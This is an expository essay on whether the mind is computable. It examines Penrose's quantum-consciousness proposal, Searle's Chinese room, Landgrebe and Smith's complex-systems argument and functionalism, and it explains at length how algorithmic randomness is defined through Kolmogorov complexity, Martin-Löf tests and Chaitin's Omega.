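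A program can tell whether shapes cover the plane in some cases. Suppose the shapes are polyominoes, which consist of equal squares joined edge to edge, like the pieces in Tetris. The program tries every way of covering a small region with them, then tries larger and larger regions. If the shapes cannot cover the plane, they must fail on some finite region, and the program eventually finds it and answers "no". If they can form a block that repeats to cover the plane, the program eventually finds the block and answers "yes". It runs for ever only on a collection that covers the plane but never in a repeating pattern. The proof that the tiling problem is undecidable therefore also showed that such collections exist. The first one found contained 20,426 shapes, and Penrose later found pairs of shapes that do the same.

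Penrose has said, according to Prospect's *Fearful Symmetry*, that tiles can represent the rules of a hypothetical universe. He described one in detail in his book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). List all the finite collections of polyominoes as S₀, S₁, S₂…, beginning with the empty collection, which covers nothing. The state of the universe at any moment is a pair of collections (Sₘ, Sₙ). Time moves in steps, and each step depends on one question about the collection on the left:

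- If Sₘ can cover the plane, the next state is (Sₘ₊₁, Sₙ).
- If Sₘ cannot cover the plane, the next state is (Sₙ, Sₘ₊₁).

Either way, the next collection on the list replaces the left-hand one. If the old left-hand collection failed to cover the plane, the two sides also swap. Suppose the universe starts at (S₀, S₀), where S₀ is the empty collection. S₀ fails to cover the plane, so the next state is (S₀, S₁). S₀ fails again, which gives (S₁, S₁). If S₁ is a single square, it covers the plane, and the universe moves to (S₂, S₁).

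Every state has exactly one successor, so this universe is deterministic, but no program can predict it. Anyone with such a program could solve the tiling problem. They would run it until the collection they were interested in first appeared on the left, and then see whether the sides changed places. Every collection eventually appears on the left, because each step moves one side a single place along the list. When a collection first appears there, the other side is no further along the list, so the two possible outcomes are easy to tell apart.

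The toy universe shows that step 6 is not logically necessary, since exact laws can be impossible to compute. But it isn't evidence that our own universe has such laws, because each step in the toy universe depends on a fact about an infinite plane, and nothing in known physics works like that.

### Quantum events in neurons

Penrose believes that our universe contains an uncomputable process and that the brain uses it. His main reason is an argument from Gödel's theorem that no algorithm accounts for human mathematical understanding. If that is right, and the brain produces this understanding, the brain's physics must include an uncomputable process. Penrose looked for a gap in known physics where such a process could occur.

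He found one in quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a superposition, which is a combination of states such as being here and being there. A computable equation governs how the combination changes. When someone measures the particle, only one of the states turns up, and in the standard theory chance alone decides which. Neither a computable equation nor pure chance gives Penrose what he needs. He told Plus that most of the others who think quantum effects matter to the mind leave quantum mechanics as it is, whereas he expects it to need changing. He proposes that a superposition ends by itself, without any measurement, after a time of roughly

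t = ħ / E,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is the energy it would take to pull two copies of the object apart against their own gravity. For an electron E is minute, so the superposition can last almost indefinitely. For a heavier object E is larger and t is shorter. Penrose suggests that the outcome is not a matter of chance and follows a law that no Turing machine can compute.

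The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help neurons and other cells keep their shape and move material around. In the theory he and Penrose developed, superpositions build up in the microtubules of many neurons and then end at the same moment. Each such event is a moment of consciousness, and its outcome affects which neurons fire.

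In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the brain's warmth and stray electric charges would destroy superpositions of this kind within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a neuron takes around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues replied with calculations that gave much longer times, though still well under a thousandth of a second. In 2020 physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported that they had looked for the faint radiation that a simple version of gravitational collapse should produce, and had not found it. This counts against that version but not against versions that predict no radiation. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College reported that rats first given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. Microtubules may therefore play some part in anaesthesia, but they could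 do so without any quantum effect.

Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018) wrote in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* that they knew of "not a shred of empirical evidence" that the brain does anything uncomputable. The results from Gran Sasso and Wellesley do not change this, because they concern whether and when quantum events happen, while Penrose's claim is about the law that decides their outcome. Even a clear demonstration of superpositions in microtubules would not show whether the outcomes are random. There is also no law to test yet. Copeland and colleagues report that Penrose assigns it to a "New Theory" whose details nobody knows.

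Penrose told Plus that if experiments show he is wrong about how quantum mechanics must change, his model of consciousness is wrong too. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* reports the conventional opinion that the theory is "almost certainly wrong". Replying to nine critics, Penrose (1996) said that they had concentrated on his logic and said virtually nothing about his biology. He maintained that he had strong reasons for the physical proposal apart from Gödel's theorem. Those reasons might support a new theory of quantum collapse, but without the argument from Gödel there is little reason to expect that theory to be uncomputable.

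Penrose believed that Turing thought a Turing machine could reproduce any physical action, including a brain's. But Copeland and colleagues point out that in a 1951 radio lecture, Turing considered that quantum mechanics might make it impossible for a computer to simulate a brain, so he did not take step 6 for granted.

### Searle's comparison with digestion

Penrose thinks that if a machine without consciousness imitated a person, its behavior would eventually reveal the difference. The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer might imitate a person perfectly, but denied that this alone would give it a mind. In a 1980 paper, he imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book for answering written questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and gives replies so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, yet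 he understands none of them. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle rejected dualism and held that brains cause minds through their biological powers, much as stomachs digest food. A computer model of digestion can represent every chemical change in the stomach without breaking down any food, and Searle thought that a computer model of a brain could likewise represent thinking without doing any. He was willing to call the brain a machine, but argued that its chemistry matters as well as its program.

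Some simulations, however, also do what they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adds numbers. The computer scientist William Rapaport mentions a program that composes in the style of Bach, and it writes music, though the music may be poor. Digestion is a change in food, so a model of digestion that changes no food does not digest. If thinking consists of working out answers and plans, a model that does this is thinking, but if thinking also requires conscious experience, Searle's comparison may hold.

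This does little to support Holloway's argument, because step 4 is about what people can do. Searle accepted that a computer could simulate whatever a brain does, so he would not agree that people recognise a language that no Turing machine can. He and Holloway agree only that a machine could pass every test of behaviour and still not have a mind.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith give a different reason for thinking that computers cannot reproduce a physical mind. The second edition of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* appeared in 2025. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, set out the argument of the first edition in eight steps, which come down to these:

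1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. It is mathematically impossible to build a model that predicts a complex system accurately.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, and that requires such a model.
4. So artificial general intelligence, meaning a single system as intelligent as a person across all kinds of task, is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith give two features that make a complex system hard to model. Averaging its behaviour over time or over many cases loses information, and what it does next depends on more than the last step or two. Conversation has both features. The average of a million conversations is little help in predicting a particular one, and a reply may refer to a remark from years before. They infer that no set of examples could adequately train a language system. They add that even approximate models fail, because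 the errors grow exponentially.

Landgrebe and Smith regard turbulence in a fluid as one of the simplest complex systems, so they think no computer can properly reproduce a fast-flowing river, let alone a brain. In Holloway's terms, they accept something close to step 4 and reject step 6. Nobody concludes that rivers are non-physical because turbulence is hard to model. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, the failure of machines to copy the mind is no better reason to think that the mind is non-physical.

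Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have confused two meanings of "cannot". Perhaps no currently known mathematics can model a brain, but it does not follow that no mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean mathematical impossibility, and they give the halting problem as an example, but they offer no comparable proof. At crucial points they write only of "existing" or "known" kinds of model. To rule out new kinds, they rely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. They also cite a textbook on complex systems whose authors, Rapaport notes, describe such systems as algorithmic and expect to understand them.

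Rapaport also questions why the model has to be so accurate. He uses "simulate" for producing the same results by any method and "emulate" for going through the same steps, perhaps in full detail. Artificial general intelligence needs only a simulation that performs within the human range. People crash cars and miss puns, so a machine that sometimes did the same would not fall short of human intelligence for that reason. People also get by with very incomplete knowledge of the world, and Rapaport argues that they have to, since anyone who attended to everything would be unable to act. He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

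The growth of errors is a serious obstacle to predicting what one particular person will do, but much less of an obstacle to producing intelligent behaviour. A weather model stops matching the real weather after a couple of weeks but goes on producing realistic storms and fronts. A simulated brain might likewise depart from the original within seconds, as the original person would have behaved differently after a bad night's sleep, and still be as intelligent.

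The claim about training data has held up least well. Landgrebe and Smith thought that no one could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, although he denies that it understands what it says.

### What functionalists think a mind is

People who think the mind is both physical and computable usually start from functionalism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s. Functionalists hold that a mental state is a pain or a belief, for example, because of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states.

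A turnstile is a simple case, with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push then turns it and locks it again. Any device that responds to coins and pushes in this way has a locked state and an unlocked state, whether it works by springs or by electronics. Functionalists think of pain in the same way, though it involves far more states. Injury usually causes pain, and pain, together with the belief that aspirin helps and the wish for relief, causes a person to take aspirin. Putnam took the idea from Turing machines, whose rules label states with letters such as A and B and define each state only by what the machine does when in it.

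If functionalism is true, a mind does not have to be made of any particular material. Rapaport quotes a thought experiment in which visitors from another planet impress us with their mathematics and poetry, and then turn out to have a mixture of gases instead of brains. Few people would then conclude that the visitors had never had a thought. Searle could agree that the visitors think, provided that the gases had the same powers as a brain, but he would deny that the poetry proves the gases have those powers.

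Functionalism is harder to apply to conscious experience. It seems possible that two people could sort, name and react to colours in exactly the same way while red looks to one of them as green looks to the other. Their experiences would then differ even though their mental states do the same jobs. Holloway's argument does not depend on this problem, because he argues from what people can do.

Functionalism does not imply that the mind is computable, since one of the roles that define mental states might require something no Turing machine can do. It does not imply physicalism either, because, as Putnam pointed out, a soul could in principle have states that play the right roles. Computationalists therefore need a separate argument about the brain.

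### Simulating a brain

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. The brain is a physical system, and together with the rest of the body it produces everything a person says and does.
2. A Turing machine can simulate the known laws of physics to any required accuracy.
3. So a Turing machine can simulate a brain closely enough to respond as a person would.

Functionalists add that such a simulation would itself have a mind.

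The phrase "to any required accuracy" describes a standard method of calculation. Suppose the voltage across a neuron's membrane is 10 millivolts above its resting level, and that each millisecond it leaks away at a rate of one tenth of whatever is left. The exact solution of this equation gives 3.68 millivolts remaining after 10 milliseconds. A program that works in steps of 1 millisecond, subtracting a tenth each time, gets 3.49. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, subtracting a hundredth each time, it gets 3.66, and with steps of 0.01 milliseconds it gets 3.68. Shorter steps can make the error as small as required. The equations for a whole brain would be vastly longer, but a program could solve them by methods of the same general kind.

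In quantum mechanics, a full description of n particles that each have two possible states takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 particles would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will ever simulate a brain atom by atom in this way. But step 4 is about what no Turing machine could do with unlimited time and tape, so the size of the description is irrelevant to it. Engineers who hope to build a working simulation must also assume that they can ignore most of the atomic detail.

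The argument also holds if some events are random. A program can calculate the probabilities and use random numbers to choose among the outcomes. It will reproduce what a brain of that kind might have done, though not what a particular brain did. People can think even though their neurons are noisy, so a simulation need not track differences much smaller than the noise.

Premise 2 is a claim about nature that evidence could overturn. Copeland and colleagues know of no evidence against the general version, that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, but they regard it as unproven. Premise 1 assumes that nothing non-physical influences what people say. Holloway complained in Mind Matters that arguments of this kind depend on an ideological commitment to unproven theories about the universe, and he is right that this one will not persuade anyone who doubts premise 1. A computationalist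 doesn't need to persuade them, because Holloway claims to show that the mind is not physical, and describing a consistent position on which step 4 is false is enough to answer him. Holloway then needs evidence for step 4 that someone could accept without already believing that the mind is non-physical.

### A lifetime as a finite string

Holloway concedes that some program could reproduce everything a person observably does, based on an argument he considers free of ideology. As far as anyone knows, the physical world is finite and discrete, meaning that it comes in separate units rather than continuous amounts. Anything finite and discrete can be described by a finite string of symbols, and some program can print that string, if only by containing a copy of it. This holds whatever the mind is made of, because its observable effects are physical.

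The argument works for speech even if space and time are continuous, because speech is made up of separate words. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years will speak about 470 million words. At six characters a word, counting spaces, that is about 2.8 billion characters, which would fit on a memory stick. Any record of what a person has said is finite, and therefore computable.

Holloway replies that an intelligent program, unlike a "regurgence", must be shorter than what it produces, and such a program need not exist. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings to serve as their programs, so at least one string has no shorter program. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. People's behaviour could therefore come from an intelligent algorithm only if that behaviour is compressible.

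What people produce is clearly compressible, as Holloway himself says, giving the example of compressed video. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English text carries only about one bit of information per letter, whereas letters chosen at random carry 4.7. Holloway also says that as long as a compact program for human action remains possible, "we should take it as the best hypothesis we have". He rejects that hypothesis only because he thinks people surpass the limit set by the halting problem, and his remarks about compression don't support that claim.

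Requiring compression also changes the question. Step 4 is the claim that no Turing machine can reproduce what people do, and a long program is as much a Turing machine as a short one. An incompressible record of someone's life would look like noise. A person who spent 80 years reading out the results of coin tosses would have an almost incompressible record and would have shown no intelligence. Barzdin's observation about 20-bit programs implies that a list of a halting oracle's answers, by contrast, would be extremely compressible. Failure to compress human behaviour would therefore be a sign of chance, not of an oracle.

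Holloway is nevertheless right that a regurgence is not intelligent, and a functionalist can explain why without mentioning its length. A recording of one side of a conversation continues in the same way whatever anyone says to it, whereas a speaker would have answered different questions differently. Functionalists define a state of mind partly by what it would have caused in situations that never arose, and a recording has no states that fit such a definition.

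One could try to repair the recording by storing a reply to every possible question. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³¹ possible messages of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Holloway may have had numbers like these in mind when he suggested that a single mind's potential actions might need a program too large for the universe to store. But a short program can generate a huge table. A multiplication table for all 1,000-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries, yet the short set of rules that schoolchildren learn can replace it. Holloway would need to show that no compact set of rules could replace the table of human replies, which the table's size alone does not establish.

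### Whether a computation is immaterial

In a 2025 podcast, Holloway and the computer engineer Robert Marks objected that computationalism undermines itself. Mind Matters' *Why the Human Mind Is Not and Cannot Be a Meat Computer* summarises the argument and credits it to Holloway. Many computationalists are materialists, but according to the argument, computations are formal structures, not physical objects, so anyone who says that the mind is a computation has conceded that the mind is immaterial.

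The word "computation" can mean a program or the process of carrying it out. A program, such as the two rules that fill a tape with 010101…, is abstract. It has no weight or location, and many different machines can follow it. When a machine follows it, the process happens in a particular place, takes time and uses energy. Computationalists hold that thinking is a process of this kind, not an abstract program.

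Copeland and colleagues draw the same distinction when discussing the engineer Konrad Zuse's theory that the universe is a computer. Some of the theory's supporters suggest that abstract mathematical objects do the computing. Copeland and colleagues answer that a computation unfolds through time as its hardware changes, whereas abstract objects never change. They illustrate the need for hardware with the Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. Its inventor, John Conway, played it with plastic counters on a Go board. Although the rules were abstract, every game he played consisted of counters appearing on the board and disappearing from it.

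If Holloway's objection were sound, it would also show that a pocket calculator is non-physical, because addition is as formal as any other computation. Functionalists hold that the form of a process matters more than its material, but it doesn't follow that the form is a separate, non-physical thing. A coin's shape, for example, isn't a separate thing from its metal.

Searle later raised the harder problem of what makes a physical process count as running one program and not another. He argued that, with enough freedom to choose labels, someone could describe the jostling molecules in a wall as running a word processor. If any object could count as running any program, saying that the brain runs a particular one would explain nothing. The usual response is that labels chosen afterwards are not enough. Someone may be able to match the wall's movements over the past minute to the steps of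 a word processor, but if a different key had been pressed, a computer would have printed a different letter while the wall would have done nothing different.

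## Whether randomness is mathematically undefinable

In his Mind Matters essay, Holloway supports his claim that randomness is "mathematically undefinable" with a theorem he credits to Andrei Kolmogorov, which says that no program computes Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem is correct, but Kolmogorov introduced this quantity to define randomness, and mathematicians still use his definition.

Kolmogorov was trying to explain why some sequences of coin tosses look suspicious. If a coin lands heads 100 times in a row, everyone suspects a trick, yet for a fair coin that sequence has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same as any other sequence of 100 tosses. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) points out that classical probability theory does not try to explain why one of these sequences looks suspicious and another does not.

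### Von Mises's definition and Ville's objection

In 1919, Richard von Mises made the first well-known attempt to define randomness. He considered an infinite sequence of results, such as heads and tails written as 0s and 1s, and imposed two conditions. The proportion of 1s must approach a limit, which is ½ for a fair coin. It must also approach the same limit in any subsequence that a gambler could pick out without seeing the results in advance, such as the tosses in prime-numbered places or those that come straight after a 0. The sequence 010101… meets the first condition but not the second, because its even-numbered places contain only 1s. As evidence that random sequences exist, von Mises pointed to the thousands of people whose systems for beating casinos had all failed in the long run.

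Von Mises did not say exactly which rules the gambler may use, and if every rule is allowed, no sequence of coin tosses is random. For any sequence, one possible rule picks exactly the places where the 0s fall. Nobody could know to use that rule, but it exists. In the 1930s Abraham Wald showed that the difficulty disappears if the rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, because a great many sequences then meet both conditions. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed a natural collection of this kind, the rules that a Turing machine can carry out, which gave the first exact definition of a random sequence.

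The definition includes sequences that nobody would call random. Jean Ville had proved in 1939 that, for any numbered list of rules, some sequence meets von Mises's conditions and yet has at least as many 0s as 1s at every point. But when someone tosses a real coin for long enough, the lead almost certainly switches back and forth between heads and tails.

Ville proposed asking instead whether a gambler could get rich by betting on the sequence. She starts with some money, can stake any part of it on the next digit, and can never go into debt. If m(x) is her capital after the digits x have appeared, fair odds require that

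m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1)) / 2,

where x0 and x1 are x followed by a 0 and by a 1. Ville called a function of this kind a *martingale*. It wins against a sequence if the capital grows beyond every limit.

A gambler can win against Ville's lopsided sequence. If the lead of the 0s grows without limit, she can start with a dollar and stake a dollar on 0 every time, so her winnings always equal the lead. Otherwise, the lead keeps returning to some value d and, from some point on, never drops below it. After that point, whenever the lead is exactly d, the next digit must be a 0, and she can safely stake everything. She doesn't know which case she is in, what d is or when that point comes, but she can divide her money among strategies for all the possibilities, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. One of them will make her money grow without limit.

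### Kolmogorov complexity

Few mathematicians worked on the problem in the 1940s and 1950s. By the 1960s many of them had written computer programs, which gave them a new way to describe the difference between 100 heads and an ordinary sequence of tosses. A short program can print the 100 heads, but probably no short program can print the ordinary sequence. Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin had this idea independently, and Kolmogorov's 1965 paper became the standard reference. *Key Developments in Algorithmic Randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2020) compares a string of 50,000 1s with the record of 50,000 coin tosses. A program for the first needs only an instruction to print "1" 50,000 times, while a program for the second almost certainly has to contain most of the string.

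If M is a machine that runs programs written in 0s and 1s, the complexity of a string x on M is

K_M(x) = the length of the shortest program that makes M print x and halt.

This depends on M, which amounts to a choice of programming language. Kolmogorov dealt with the difficulty by using a universal machine. Number all the possible machines M₀, M₁, M₂… and build a machine U that reads a row of e 1s followed by a 0 as an instruction to imitate Mₑ on the rest of the program. Any program for Mₑ then becomes a program for U with e + 1 extra bits, so for every string x,

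K_U(x) ≤ K_Mₑ(x) + e + 1.

The extra term depends on the machine but not on the string. Since any two universal machines can simulate each other, the complexities they assign to a string differ by at most a constant. Mathematicians therefore fix one universal machine and write simply K(x).

A program written in one language will run in another with an interpreter in front of it. If the interpreters between two languages are each a million bits long, switching languages changes a string's complexity by at most a million bits. This hardly matters for a string of a trillion bits, but it can matter a great deal for a string of a thousand bits, since one can always design a language in which a particular string has a one-bit program.

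Kolmogorov proposed that a string is random if no much shorter program prints it. Most strings are random in this sense, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. A program that compresses a 1,000-bit string by more than 10 bits is at most 989 bits long, and there are only 2⁹⁹⁰ − 1 programs that short, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20 bits.

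Bienvenu and Shen warn that no sharp line separates random from non-random strings of a given length. The classification depends on the choice of universal machine, which affects K, and on how many bits of compression are tolerated. But once a machine and a tolerance c are fixed, every string x of n bits either satisfies K(x) ≥ n − c or does not.

### Why no program computes K

The proof that K is not computable resembles a paradox about the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can name in fewer than fifteen words". The phrase has twelve words, so it seems to name the number after all.

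Suppose that some program computes K(x) for every string x. Another program could use it as follows:

- Go through all the strings of 0s and 1s, shortest first.
- Compute K for each one.
- Print the first string whose complexity is at least one million, and halt.

There must be such a string, because only finitely many programs are shorter than a million bits. Now suppose that the program for K takes up 100,000 bits and the other instructions, including the number one million, take up another 1,000. The whole program is 101,000 bits long, but it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the program for K were much longer, we could replace the million with a billion or a trillion, which would add only a few digits. So no program computes K.

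As with Richard's paradox, replacing a vague term ("name") with an exact one ("print") turns the contradiction into a theorem. The theorem also presupposes that K has a definition, since nobody can prove that a function is uncomputable without first specifying it.

### What a test can establish

Although no program computes K, a program can approach it from above. It runs all possible programs side by side, a few steps each, and records the shortest one that has printed x so far. The length of that program is an upper limit on K(x) and eventually falls to the true value. But nobody can be sure when that has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x.

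Non-randomness is therefore semi-decidable. If a short program prints a string, the search will eventually find that program, which proves that the string isn't random. For example, the first million binary digits of π pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, but a short program prints them.

Randomness is not semi-decidable. Any procedure that never wrongly certifies a string as random can certify only finitely many strings. If it could certify infinitely many, a short program could run the procedure until it certified a string longer than a billion bits, and then print that string. The program would be much shorter than the string, so the string would not be random and the certificate would be wrong.

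Chaitin applied similar reasoning to mathematical proof. His incompleteness theorem, which Bienvenu and Shen call probably his most famous discovery, applies to any system of axioms that proves no false statements and whose proofs a machine can check. For each such system, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has complexity greater than L.

To see why, suppose that the axioms and the rules for checking proofs fit into a program of 10,000 bits, and let L be 20,000. A slightly longer program could search all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity greater than 20,000, then print that string. If it succeeded, a program of little more than 10,000 bits would have printed a string that needs more than 20,000, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists.

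Yet there are plenty of such strings. If someone tosses a fair coin 30,000 times, the chance that the result has a complexity of 20,000 or less is below 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹. Its complexity therefore almost certainly exceeds 20,000, but the axioms cannot prove this. Adding the statement as a new axiom would make it provable, but the resulting system would be longer and have its own, higher limit.

These results support step 1 of Holloway's argument for strings. Tests can show that a string is not random, but no method can show in general that a string is random. A string is random if no short program prints it, so finding one such program proves the string is not random, while a long search that finds none does not prove that it is. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is hard to confirm for the same reason, but that doesn't make "sum of two primes" undefinable.

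Holloway also makes the separate claim that no test can tell us whether a *process* is random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* explains that whether something happens by chance depends on the process that led to it. A coin that someone has placed heads up looks the same as one that landed that way. A fair coin can also produce 100 heads in a row, which would be a non-random string from a chance process.

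For processes, the negative half of step 1 is too strong. A fair coin can produce any sequence of results, so a test can make it extremely unlikely that a coin is fair but cannot strictly rule it out. The positive half is less of a problem than it seems, because someone with good reason to think a coin is fair can be almost certain that a long record of its tosses is incompressible, even without a proof. If by "random" Holloway means "happening by chance", Kolmogorov gave probability exact axioms in 1933, although philosophers still disagree about what makes an event have the chance it has.

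### Martin-Löf's definition

Mathematicians can draw a sharp line between random and non-random infinite sequences. The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf first tried to define a random sequence as one whose opening stretches are all incompressible, up to a fixed constant. This fails with Kolmogorov's original version of complexity because, as Martin-Löf proved, every sequence has infinitely many n for which the complexity of the first n digits is at most n − log₂ n. For a stretch of about a million digits, that would be a saving of about 20 bits.

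He then turned to statistical tests, which check whether a sequence has properties that a fair coin produces with probability 1, such as equal proportions of 0s and 1s in the long run. A random sequence should have all of these properties, but no sequence does. For any particular sequence α, a coin has probability 1 of producing a different sequence, so being different from α is one of the properties, and α lacks it. In 1966 Martin-Löf avoided this problem by allowing only tests that a program can carry out.

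A *Martin-Löf test* is a program that produces a list of finite strings for each number i = 1, 2, 3…. Let Uᵢ be the set of infinite sequences that begin with a string on the ith list. The probability that a fair coin produces a sequence in Uᵢ must be at most 2⁻ⁱ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uᵢ. It is *Martin-Löf random* if it passes all such tests.

For example, one test detects sequences with a 0 in every even-numbered place. Its ith list contains all strings of 2i digits with 0s in the even-numbered places, and 2i coin tosses produce one of these strings with probability 2⁻ⁱ. A sequence with a 0 in every even-numbered place belongs to every Uᵢ, so it fails the test. If a sequence's first 1 in an even-numbered place is at place 20, the sequence belongs to U₁ through U₉ but not to U₁₀, so it passes. The levels are like significance levels in statistics, since each one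 requires stronger evidence to reject a sequence than the one before.

There are only as many tests as programs, so the tests can be numbered, and a coin has probability zero of producing a sequence that fails any given test. A coin tossed forever would therefore produce a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1. That sequence would be uncomputable, because any program that prints a sequence can be turned into a test that the sequence fails. Martin-Löf showed that there is a single universal test that every non-random sequence fails.

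Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently restored the connection with compression. They used a version of K in which no program is the beginning of a longer one, so the machine can tell where a program ends. With this version, a sequence A is Martin-Löf random if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every n,

K(first n digits of A) ≥ n − c.

Schnorr also proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if no martingale (a betting strategy) whose values a program can approximate from below wins against it. So Martin-Löf's tests, Kolmogorov's incompressibility and Ville's gambling lead to the same class of sequences, although they start from quite different ideas.

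### A random number with an exact definition

Chaitin found a particular number whose binary digits are random in this sense. Feed the universal machine a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that the machine halts is

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. If the only programs that halted were 0, 110 and 1110, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16, which is 0.1011 in binary. On a real universal machine infinitely many programs halt, and the exact value of Ω depends on the machine.

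The first n digits of Ω are enough to solve the halting problem for all programs of up to n bits. The method is to run every program in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts. Eventually the total reaches the number formed by the first n digits. After that, no other program of n bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and take the total above Ω. Since no Turing machine solves the halting problem, Ω is not computable.

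The digits of Ω are random for a related reason. Anyone who knows the first n digits can find every string that has a program of n bits or fewer, by running those programs until all that will ever halt have halted. A short program can then print a string that is not among them. If the first n digits could be compressed by much more than the length of that short program, the string would have a program of fewer than n bits, which contradicts how it was chosen.

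Ω is random and uncomputable, but it has an exact definition. Holloway's inference from "not computable" to "not definable" therefore fails for Ω, and also for the property of being random. One formula of arithmetic can express the condition that no program shorter than n − c bits prints x, and another can express Levin and Schnorr's condition for infinite sequences. Mathematicians proved that randomness is undecidable, not that it is undefinable. Some researchers have used K to define intelligence.

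### Whether one definition is correct

A better case for Holloway's claim starts from mathematicians' disagreement over which of several definitions of randomness is right. Schnorr thought Martin-Löf's was too strict. It includes betting strategies for which a program can approximate the gambler's capital only from below, and there may be no way to compute how close the estimate is. Schnorr saw no good reason to include them. If a program must be able to calculate the capital to any required accuracy, the sequences that no gambler can beat are called *computably random*.

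Schnorr also objected that a gambler might get rich so slowly that she would never notice. He therefore counted only gamblers whose capital keeps rising above a growing target that a program can calculate. A sequence is *Schnorr random* if none of these gamblers can beat it. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither statement is true in reverse.

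Schnorr's definition has drawbacks too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness*, there is a Schnorr random sequence in which the digits in the odd-numbered places can be computed from those in the even-numbered places, and vice versa. Some Schnorr random sequences don't satisfy von Mises's conditions, so a gambling system could exploit them. Schnorr's reasoning also assumes that a sequence can be non-random only if some procedure would reveal it, but things often have properties that nobody can detect. These are good reasons to prefer Martin-Löf's definition to Schnorr's, though they don't show that Martin-Löf's is the only correct one.

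Other definitions of randomness are stricter. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can calculate Ω digit by digit, so Ω is not random if tests may use that oracle. In 1981 Stuart Kurtz described an infinite series of increasingly strict definitions, and Franklin and Porter explain that each step amounts to giving the tests a more powerful oracle. What counts as random therefore depends on which oracle the tests may use. If the mind were a complete oracle, which goes further than Holloway's claim that it is an oracle, a person could in principle predict every digit of Ω.

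Many specialists nevertheless think that the problem has been solved. *Randomness* (2015), a paper on quantum and classical randomness, describes a "Martin-Löf-Chaitin thesis", the claim that Martin-Löf's definition captures the true notion of randomness. Like the Church–Turing thesis, it cannot be mathematically proved or refuted. But the evidence for the Church–Turing thesis is stronger in one respect, because the main definitions of effective calculation proposed in the 1930s all turned out to be equivalent, whereas natural changes to Martin-Löf's definition often produce a different class of sequences.

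Christopher Porter rejects the thesis and the others like it. In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), he argues that mathematicians should judge a definition of randomness by whether it captures a notion of being typical "almost everywhere", rather than by whether it captures the intuitive conception. Many theorems hold for almost every number, meaning that a number chosen at random has probability zero of being an exception. For example, Henri Lebesgue proved that a function whose total rise and fall is finite has a definite slope at almost every point.

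Definitions of randomness can identify the exceptions to Lebesgue's theorem exactly. Osvald Demuth's work led to the result that a number is Martin-Löf random if and only if every computable function of bounded variation has a slope there. A similar theorem about a narrower class of functions characterizes the Schnorr random numbers. Because each definition fits a different theorem, it is hard to argue that only one of them describes what is typical.

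If Porter is right, no definition is *the* definition of randomness. Holloway needs the stronger conclusion that there is no definition at all. "Average" can refer to the mean, the median or the mode, and the best choice depends on the purpose, but that doesn't make averages mathematically undefinable. Holloway could reply that people have a single idea of randomness that all the formal definitions miss. He would then have to say what that idea is, and the uncomputability of K wouldn't help, because K belongs to one of the formal definitions.

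One candidate for an undefinable kind of randomness is a sequence with no pattern at all, which would pass every conceivable test. Von Mises and Martin-Löf both found that no sequence can do this. But a description can be well defined even if nothing fits it. For example, "the largest whole number" has a clear meaning, although no such number exists.

Holloway's claim comes closest to being true if we call a sequence random when it passes every test that the language of arithmetic can describe. A coin produces such a sequence with probability 1, but no formula of arithmetic defines the property. Suppose that one did. A version of Ω constructed with a powerful enough oracle from Kurtz's series would satisfy the formula, because it has every property of the formula's logical complexity that almost all sequences have. But arithmetic can also define this version of Ω, so it can describe the test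 "differs from this number", which the number fails. The formula therefore applies to a sequence that is not random in this sense, which is a contradiction.

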